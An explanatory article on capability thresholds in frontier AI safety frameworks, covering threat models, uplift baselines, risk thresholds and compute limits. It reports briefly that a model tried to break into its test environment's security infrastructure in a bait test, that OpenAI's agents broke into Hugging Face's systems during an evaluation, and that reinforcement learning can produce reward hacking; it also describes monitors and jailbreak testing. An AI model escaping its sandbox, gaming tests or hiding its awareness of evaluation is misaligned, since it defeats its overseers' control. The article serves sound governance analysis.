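# Capability thresholds in AI risk governance and the difficulty of specifying them in advance

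## What capability thresholds are and how they are used

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, specified in advance, at which a developer or a government should add safeguards, slow down or stop. Most existing thresholds come from the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, which publish them in policies known as safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI promised that if a model reached that level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls to match. In September 2026, the company announced that one of its models, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

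People in the field call this kind of promise an if-then commitment. It is appealing because people can agree on what to do if a dangerous ability emerges without agreeing on when that might happen. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy but could emerge rapidly. Such commitments are hard to write because the author has to describe an ability that no one has yet observed, and do so precisely enough that people will recognise it later.

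### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability means what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to get the best out of it. Propensity means what the model tends to do. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did with Astra. OpenAI, in *Path to Astra* (2026), described a bait test built from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models write attacks on software. The testers watched whether a model would try to break into the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Yet Astra was much the better hacker, and for a capability threshold only that matters. (The bait result also assumes that Astra did not recognise the bait, which is harder to check.)

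Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and it depends on many factors besides the model. A risk threshold limits risk directly, regardless of which capability causes it. Aviation regulators, for example, cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that such limits are the most closely linked to what society cares about. But aviation regulators have long records of failures to draw on, and no such records exist for frontier AI.

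A limit on the computing power used to train a model is at the other extreme. Anyone with the figures can check it, but it is a poor measure of danger, because better methods let developers build risky models with less computing power, and many large models are harmless. The Frontier Model Forum would use it at best as a first filter. The Forum says most frameworks settled on capability thresholds as a compromise, since they are closer to harm than computing power and easier to measure than risk. It also describes outcome thresholds, which it credits to Meta. Under this approach, the developer names an intolerable outcome and asks whether its model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to it.

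Capability thresholds differ from lists of forbidden behaviours, which concern what a system does. If a rule says that no AI system may copy itself onto outside computers without permission, any breach is already a wrong. Crossing a capability threshold harms nobody by itself, and a model can cross one during a laboratory test while doing exactly what the testers asked.

Real documents do not always fit these definitions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting on their own and of subterfuge. A company could cross that threshold by giving an existing model wider access.

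### The chain from threat model to decision

A capability threshold is based on a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm with AI and by which steps. OpenAI sets binding thresholds for an area of ability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to harm, and the relevant ability must be measurable. The harm must be severe (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI lists others, such as a model's ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown, for further research. The measurability criterion is sensible, since a threshold nobody can test does little, but it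 means that a danger can lack a binding threshold simply because the science of measuring it is immature.

The threshold follows from the threat model. OpenAI, for example, sets two levels for cybersecurity. The lower, High, covers a large increase in a familiar danger, in which a model could remove the bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks criminals can mount. The higher, Critical, covers an unprecedented danger, in which a single actor could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own.

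In testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI did not rely on this score alone, because material about those flaws might have been in the training data. It assembled 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a further round led by human experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system.

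This is strong evidence, but it does not directly show that the threshold was met. The definition requires success on "many" critical systems, while the expert tests that OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI's definition included no score that would have settled the matter, so people had to judge that success on these systems indicated success on many.

Developers also choose safeguards to fit the threat model. OpenAI considered two routes to harm, malicious users and a model that takes unauthorised action. Against misuse, it trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests and reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for selected testers. In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI added automated filters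 and account checks. Against unauthorised action, it set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the monitors' overhead at roughly 20% of the computing they watch over.

The process ends with a decision, which at OpenAI is made by the company's leadership. They approve or reject recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the board has oversight. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had separately paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company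 that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. It released Astra two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI had promised to halt development, but it paused only partially, for some weeks, and continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. The wording of the promise arguably allows this, since the halt lasts only until OpenAI judges that it has specified adequate safeguards. Someone who read the promise in 2025 might well have expected a stricter halt. Still, the threshold changed what the company did and set back its schedule.

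### Knowing when a model has crossed the line

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. The British government advised developers early on to define thresholds so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes this advice and collects complaints that the frameworks fall short of it. One complaint is that OpenAI's first framework used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which reasonable people could interpret differently. The 2025 version improves on this by specifying the person receiving help (a novice with basic technical training) and the point of comparison (the tools available in 2021). However, it still asks for "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which leaves "meaningful" open to interpretation.

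Even a clearly worded threshold can be hard to apply. After two and a half years with its policy, Anthropic called pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

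Under an older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model that was sufficiently far below the capability thresholds, or one that had passed them and had the stronger safeguards in place. A model that was close to a threshold but not clearly over it fit neither description. Anthropic applied the safeguards to such models anyway. A company can choose to do that when it only suspects a model has crossed a threshold, but it is much harder to persuade a competitor or a legislature to act on a suspicion. Anthropic concedes that its own doubts made a weak case for wider action.

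### How the frameworks came about

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restates the original pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says this included pausing if the measures were not ready. The first version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 and deliberately left level 4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it better understood what such models would be like. It first activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025.

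OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which risks would be unacceptable without mitigation, and to publish frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Pistillo reports that 17 Chinese developers had made similar voluntary commitments by January 2025.

Legislators then made part of this compulsory. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all call on frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for severe risks. Some of these rules use limits on computing power to define which developers are covered. Developers still largely choose their own capability thresholds. OpenAI (2026) responded in May with a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance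 Framework*. Its risk tiers cover harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in the company's *Preparedness Framework*, so OpenAI now works with two overlapping lists.

As of December 2026, the newest version of Anthropic's policy is 3.4, in force since 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). It builds on a February rewrite that separated the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. OpenAI judged Astra under version 2 of its framework, dated April 2025, and said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Google DeepMind issued the third version of its framework in September 2025.

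### How a language model acquires its abilities

All these frameworks depend on testing models after at least part of their training, because of how developers make models. A language model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer's software feeds the model a very large amount of text, split into words or parts of words called tokens. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the numbers so that the model would have given the actual next token a higher probability.

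Loss is the measure of how badly the model predicts. For each token one takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next, and reverses the sign; the loss is the average of these penalties over the text:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a text has two words, each a single token, and the model gave the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.25. The penalties are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, about 1.04. A model that gave both words a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 2.8, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among 2.8 words.

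The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers or carries out tasks with software tools, and a person, another model or an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program runs, scores the result. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The pauses at OpenAI in August 2026 concerned this kind of training. Reinforcement learning can add abilities quickly, but it can also teach a model to get high scores without doing what the developer wanted, which is called reward hacking.

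Neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning requires the developer to list the abilities that the finished model will have. Pretraining rewards better prediction of text, and the loss is averaged over recipes, court rulings and computer code, so developers cannot tell from a lower loss whether the model has learned to attack a browser. Reinforcement learning trains the model on particular tasks, but the skills it learns can carry over to others. OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning were making new capabilities possible with less training than before, which meant more frequent releases and a need for tests that could keep up.

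### What the author has to settle beforehand

Someone writing a threshold has to decide which ability matters before the model exists. It is easy to test whether a model knows a lot of biology, but that knowledge is little evidence that it can make a weapon. The ability to complete every step of making a weapon is close to the harm, but much harder to test safely.

Whoever sets a threshold must also decide which users to consider. OpenAI defines its High level in biology by what a novice could do with the model's help, and one of its criteria for Critical by what an expert could do. For novel weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates, and whether the model could replace one of the few hundred or so specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Both companies are concerned with uplift, the amount by which the model raises someone's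 chance of success. They measure it from different baselines. OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Authors have been least able to commit themselves on how to measure the ability. Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Even a well-chosen test can underestimate a model's ability if the testers do not try hard enough to draw out its best performance. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for doing this, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, although it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

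Finally, the response has to be specific enough to bind its author and still make sense for a model that nobody has seen. In April 2025, OpenAI could list security controls and protections against misuse in some detail for its High level, but for Critical it could promise little more than to stop until it had worked out what the safeguards should be.

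## From what a model can do to how much harm results

A model's capabilities cause harm only when someone uses them, or when the model itself acts in a setting where it can do damage. The amount of harm depends on who has access to the model, what those people could already do without it, what else they need, and what defences they face. Anyone who sets a capability threshold has to make assumptions about all these factors, and usually states only some of them.

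Access to a model's dangerous capabilities can change even when the model does not. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in Anthropic's protections against biological misuse, during which the company's classifiers (automated filters for dangerous requests) were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The models were no more capable in those exchanges than in others, but a barrier to misuse was missing. How much risk this added depends on how many of the contractors might have wanted to misuse a model. That number is probably small, but capability tests don't measure it.

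Most thresholds for weapons concern novices, because novices far outnumber experts and can learn more from a model. Experts need less help but can do more with it. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A threshold about novices would not cover these scientists.

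People who want to cause harm usually need more than information. OpenAI has no binding threshold for nuclear weapons, partly because building one also requires fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge. The physical barriers in biology are lower. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier that remains but is not absolute. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that information alone may not be enough to make a biological weapon. It therefore recommends using its biological threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

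The amount of harm also depends on defences, which is why some people would put more effort into strengthening them than into limiting models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points, broke into company networks, stole data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. The model was much weaker than Astra, but the criminal had access to it and the victims' defences did not keep it out. Even if every victim had paid the maximum, the total would have been $8.5 million, far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI calls "severe harm".

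### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how these factors combine:

added events per year = actors × share who try each year × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a certain kind of attack and 1% of them try each year, which makes ten attempts. If the model raises the success rate from 0.1% to 1% of attempts, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.1 a year. The increase of 0.09 a year is about one additional attack every 11 years.

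Now suppose there are only 100 such people, perhaps because the developer checks who its users are. Together they would typically make one attempt a year. Suppose too that the model raises the success rate only from 0.1% to 0.3%. It then adds 0.002 attacks a year, or one every 500 years. That is 45 times fewer than in the previous case, although the model and its test scores are the same.

One model can raise the success rate by such different amounts because its effect depends on how many attackers already have the right knowledge and how many can get past the other obstacles, such as finding materials and escaping notice. Suppose the model supplies the knowledge to anyone who asks. If only 10% of those who try would have had it anyway, and 1% of those who have it get past the other obstacles, the model raises the success rate from 0.1% to 1%. If a third would have had it anyway, and better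 defences mean that only 0.3% of those who have it get past the other obstacles, the same model raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

The formula counts attacks without regard to how many people each one kills, and it assumes that the model does not affect how many people try. If the model in the first case also led twice as many people to try, it would add 0.19 attacks a year instead of 0.09.

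A developer's tests mostly measure one part of the formula, the success rate with the model, and they provide only indirect evidence of it. Anthropic ran a long laboratory trial to get more direct evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Estimating how many people would try is a job for intelligence agencies and criminologists, who can't do it with much confidence either.

### Two thresholds, word by word

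Anthropic's threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help" individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of such a background.

Suppose a model raises a biology graduate's chance of making and using a known weapon from 0.1% to 0.3%. It does almost nothing for graduates in other subjects, who cannot tell its good advice from its bad. It helps people make the weapon but not use it, and the weapon could kill several hundred people. Each phrase in the threshold can be read to mean that this model has crossed it or that it has not.

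| Anthropic's phrase | Crossed, if the phrase means | Not crossed, if the phrase means |
|---|---|---|
| "significantly help" | multiplying the chance of success (here by three) | making success reasonably likely (here 997 in 1,000 still fail) |
| "basic technical backgrounds" | a degree in at least one technical subject | a typical degree in any technical subject |
| "create/obtain and deploy" | helping with any step, so that the whole becomes likelier | helping with both making and using the weapon |
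| "catastrophic damages" | hundreds of deaths | harm on the scale of a global crisis |

Anthropic generally uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A strict reading of that standard would exclude many attacks that most people would call catastrophes.

OpenAI's High level for the same field requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices "to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" means that the help must change what would otherwise have happened. Suppose that most of the people whom the imagined model helps would have succeeded without it after several more years with the tools of 2021. The model is High if getting there sooner counts as a meaningful difference, but not if the model has to make possible what was otherwise out of reach.

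OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a "basic relevant technical background". A biology degree is relevant but may be more than basic. The imagined model helps novices if biology graduates count as novices, but it probably does not if a novice is someone who has taken one introductory course.

The word "enables" has an even wider range of possible meanings. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the document, points out that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The imagined model enables an extra 0.2%, which meets the first reading but falls far short of the second. "Known threats" is also ambiguous. The imagined weapon is known, so it counts on a literal reading, but it could kill several hundred people, fewer than the thousands of casualties that OpenAI's framework requires for severe harm.

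OpenAI has worded the threshold in more than one way. *ChatGPT agent*, its safety document for a product that acts on a user's behalf, describes the threshold as helping a novice "to create severe biological harm". A model that helps someone make a dangerous substance, but not use it, could meet the framework's wording but not this one. OpenAI treated the product as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it met the threshold.

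These two companies are typical. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' biological thresholds all describe the amount of help with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". It concedes that developers therefore have to use their own judgement, which makes results hard to compare across companies.

More exact wording is possible. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy specified that the would-be attackers had funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise, and it compared the model with the online resources of 2023. The current entry for known weapons has none of these details. For novel weapons, however, the company made its wording more exact. It used to ask whether a model could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state programme, and it now asks whether the model could replace a scarce specialist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this threshold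 among those the company had recently updated. The new wording is an improvement because people have some idea of what a specialist contributes to a team.

Magic, a smaller AI developer, put numbers into its threshold for cyberattacks. One test is whether a model would cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by at least ten times. Another is whether a talented undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing would have a "substantial chance" of success. "Substantial chance" is still vague, and a tenfold fall in cost can be measured only if someone knows the present cost.

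OpenAI's wording may change when the company revises its framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Limiting the risk itself

Because capability is an imperfect guide to harm, developers could set limits on harm instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for doing so. It suggests, for example, a rule that an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

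Aviation regulators in the United States, for example, cap catastrophic failures at one per billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

A risk threshold would distinguish between the two invented cases in the calculation above, but a capability threshold would not. Suppose a regulator allowed a model to add at most 0.01 attacks a year. The model would exceed that limit nine times over in the first case and be well within it in the second.

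Koessler and colleagues see several other advantages in deciding beforehand how much risk to accept. A company that has done so will find it harder to justify accepting more when a profitable model is ready. It can allocate its safety budget consistently across dangers. It can also replace a safeguard with a better one as long as the risk stays below the limit, whereas a rule that requires a specific safeguard for a given ability may lock in a poor choice.

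Despite this, they advise companies to rely primarily on capability thresholds for now, mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI reliably. A company that has to keep its risk estimate below a set number also has an incentive to estimate low. Setting that number requires weighing possible deaths against benefits and the cost of safeguards, which is particularly difficult for a technology with so many uses.

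They would therefore use risk thresholds earlier, to help set capability thresholds. A developer would first state how much risk is acceptable, then map the ways a model could contribute to harm. It would then look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and for the safeguards that would bring it back down. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to work out which safety measures are adequate.

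This procedure could give "significantly help" a definite meaning. With ten attempts a year, the invented limit of 0.01 added attacks a year would allow a model to raise the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.2%, while with one attempt a year it would allow an increase of one percentage point, to 1.1%. The right capability threshold therefore depends heavily on how many people are trying, which the developer cannot find out by studying its model.

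The objection about uncertainty is strong here. If the number of attempts a year could be anywhere from one to 100, the permissible rise in the success rate could be anywhere from one percentage point down to a hundredth of a point, and no realistic trial would detect a rise as small as the lower figure. Errors also multiply. If the estimates of the number of actors, the share who try and the rise in success could each be ten times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction.

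That seems a good reason not to let such a number determine whether to release a model, but a weaker reason to leave numbers out when setting capability thresholds. A developer who writes "significantly help" without estimating anything knows no more about attackers and defences, and still makes assumptions about them that nobody else can see. Critics can at least correct a rough estimate. Koessler and colleagues similarly want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They add that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears most of it.

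### Attempts to put numbers on the risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains some of the few official figures for how much harm counts as catastrophic. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed type, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

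OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of casualties, at least 40 times California's figure, and its threshold for damage is at least 100 times California's. An attack that killed 200 people could therefore be a catastrophe under Californian law but too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's voluntary framework. Anthropic sets no figure for catastrophic risk in its policy and deals with the legal definition in separate documents.

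The law's figures also cover only severity. "Foreseeable and material" describes likelihood, but it leaves open whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 51 deaths is enough. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, but the threshold gives no number for either.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point to two 2025 proposals for estimating the likelihoods, one by Wisakanto and colleagues and one by Campos and colleagues. Both adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues explain why these are difficult to transfer to AI. What a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what systems they build around it, and most organisations do not systematically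 list the ways someone could misuse their models. An estimate that adds up the known routes to harm may well be too low because it leaves out the routes nobody has thought of.

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks for cyber risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors that influence one another, together with a probability for each factor given the ones that affect it. Its main advantage is that people can combine different kinds of evidence (test results, incident records, expert opinion) and update the risk estimate when any of it changes.

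Their case study is phishing, in which a criminal tricks people with a fake message. The numbers here are again invented. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can write messages as convincing as a professional fraudster's, and that convincing messages fool 10% of recipients while ordinary ones fool 2%. The chance of fooling any one person is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2%, or 6%. If a new test raises the 50% to 90%, that chance rises to 9.2%. If email providers then improve their filters so that half the messages never arrive, it falls to 4.6%, but a capability test would not detect that change.

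The method makes assumptions visible, but it does not supply the data. Phishing is a favourable case because criminals send enormous numbers of messages and defenders can count how many succeed. Biological attacks are so rare that most of the probabilities would be expert guesses. Jackson and colleagues offer a way to turn broad concerns into quantities that people can measure and monitor, but they do not propose a definitive threshold, even for cyber risk.

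### Compared with what?

Uplift is the difference a model makes compared with a baseline, so its size depends on the baseline. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is roughly search engines and specialised software, while Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons includes the AI models of 2023. Amazon and Meta compare a model with other currently available resources. In some of its cyber scenarios, Meta also asks whether the model would do the job for much less than hiring a criminal on the black market would cost.

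Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice's chance of success is 0.1% with a search engine, 0.2% with the best models of 2023, 0.28% with a rival's current model and 0.3% with the new model. The new model triples the chance compared with the search engine, but raises it by half compared with the 2023 models and by only 7% compared with the rival's model. Its developer could honestly call the increase significant or negligible, depending on which baseline it chose.

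The Frontier Model Forum describes the choice of baseline as an open problem. If developers always compare a new model with what is currently available, the baseline rises with every release. Suppose each new model improved the success rate by 20% over the best one before it. Each developer could regard its own contribution as small, but after ten releases the success rate would be about six times as high. Comparing with the tools of a fixed year, such as 2021, prevents this. But that comparison becomes less informative over time, because eventually even models that add nothing to what attackers can already get will be far better than the 2021 tools. It also becomes harder to test, because search engines now show AI-written answers, which testers have to remove to recreate what a person could have found in 2021.

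Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear who is deciding what. A government deciding how much to spend on defences should care about the total change since some fixed date, whichever company caused it. A company assessing whether its own release will make things worse has good reason to look at what attackers could use instead. It also matters how long those alternatives will last, because a rival can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that people have downloaded.

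OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline. Its threshold refers to 2021, but its safeguards can depend on competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. AI Lab Watch welcomed the clause, mainly because OpenAI promised to announce any change, but did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival. Even if every company did stay more protective, each could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, and the total risk could rise substantially before any company judged its own contribution to be meaningful.

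## Predicting capabilities from computing power and training loss

Developers set capability thresholds before the models exist, so they would like to predict what the next model will be able to do. They can predict its loss (how badly it predicts text) quite accurately from the computing power they plan to use in training. It is much harder to predict a particular capability, such as whether the model will be able to break into a browser. Some people have therefore proposed limits on computing power or loss instead of capability thresholds, and in late 2026 senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about whether a limit on loss would work.

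### Why loss is easier to predict than abilities

In 2020, a team led by the physicist Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers spend more computing power on training. Researchers now usually write the curve as

loss = floor + A / C^α

where C is the computing power, and A and α are numbers that researchers estimate by training small models. The floor is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. Kaplan's team left out the floor and put α at about 0.05, which means that ten times as much computing power cut the loss by about 11%. OpenAI used a curve of this kind to predict the final loss of GPT-4 from models that took at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

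The curve is smooth largely because loss is an average over a huge number of tokens. Suppose one token in a million in the test text belongs to a tricky step in a cyberattack, and a new model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1. The model has gone from nearly hopeless at that step to fairly good, but its overall loss has fallen by only 0.000004. A developer who had predicted the overall loss perfectly would have learned nothing about the step. *GPT 4.5*, a set of online research notes, quotes a speaker in a discussion of that model as saying that developers can predict the loss, but that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

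### Sudden jumps in ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which means it can't be predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. On simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at around 2 × 10²² operations. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a dangerous model could follow a harmless one without warning.

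Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right |
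|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a test gives no partial credit, its scores can jump suddenly even though the model is improving steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement looked smooth. They also found that over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

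This is only partly reassuring for threshold writers, because causing harm often requires completing the whole task. An attack on a hardened system may need every step to work, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one and the jump in danger is real. The jump is sharper for longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step task about three times in 100,000, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 37% of the time.

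The reply does offer a way to anticipate the jump. A tester who measures the steps separately and finds 90% accuracy knows that a modest improvement would make the whole attack feasible, even if the model has never completed one. This is a good reason to test steps as well as whole tasks, but the resulting estimate can be far too high or too low. If a model succeeds at nine steps 99% of the time and at the tenth only 1% of the time, its average of 89% suggests a 32% chance of completing the task, but the true chance is 0.9%. If instead the model succeeds at each of ten steps 80% of the time, but notices its mistakes and can try each step twice, its accuracy per step rises to 96% and its chance of finishing the task rises from 11% to 66%. A tester therefore needs to know what the steps are, which one is the bottleneck and whether an attacker can retry, and may have to guess at these for a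 kind of attack that nobody has carried out.

Researchers have since found reasons besides scoring methods why particular abilities are hard to forecast. On a multiple-choice test, the result depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model might raise its probability for the right answer from 20% to 30%, which lowers its loss, and still start to fail the question because its probability for one wrong answer has risen from 15% to 35%. Forecasts that predict the loss and then use it to predict the test score also compound the errors of both steps. By late 2025, researchers had got better results by predicting the score directly from the size of the training run, at least for models of up to 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards.

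Average scores are easier to forecast than individual ones. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula using only each model's loss after pretraining and its release date accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. But a threshold usually concerns one dangerous ability, and a model with an unremarkable average score can be unusually good at chemistry.

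Abilities also depend on what developers choose to train. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of progress sped up around when reasoning models arrived, but the fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, did not. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. To predict this difference, a forecaster would have needed to know what developers planned to train for as well as their computing budgets.

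### Limits on computing power

Legislators who wanted something measurable have mostly chosen computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications). The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models by a threshold ten times as high, 10²⁶ operations.

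The best argument for such limits is that a developer knows before training starts whether it will exceed them. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations, and one with a trillion parameters and the same number of tokens takes about 10²⁶. No one has to agree on what a dangerous ability is or design a test for it, and the limits don't affect most universities and small companies. Large training runs are also hard to hide. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

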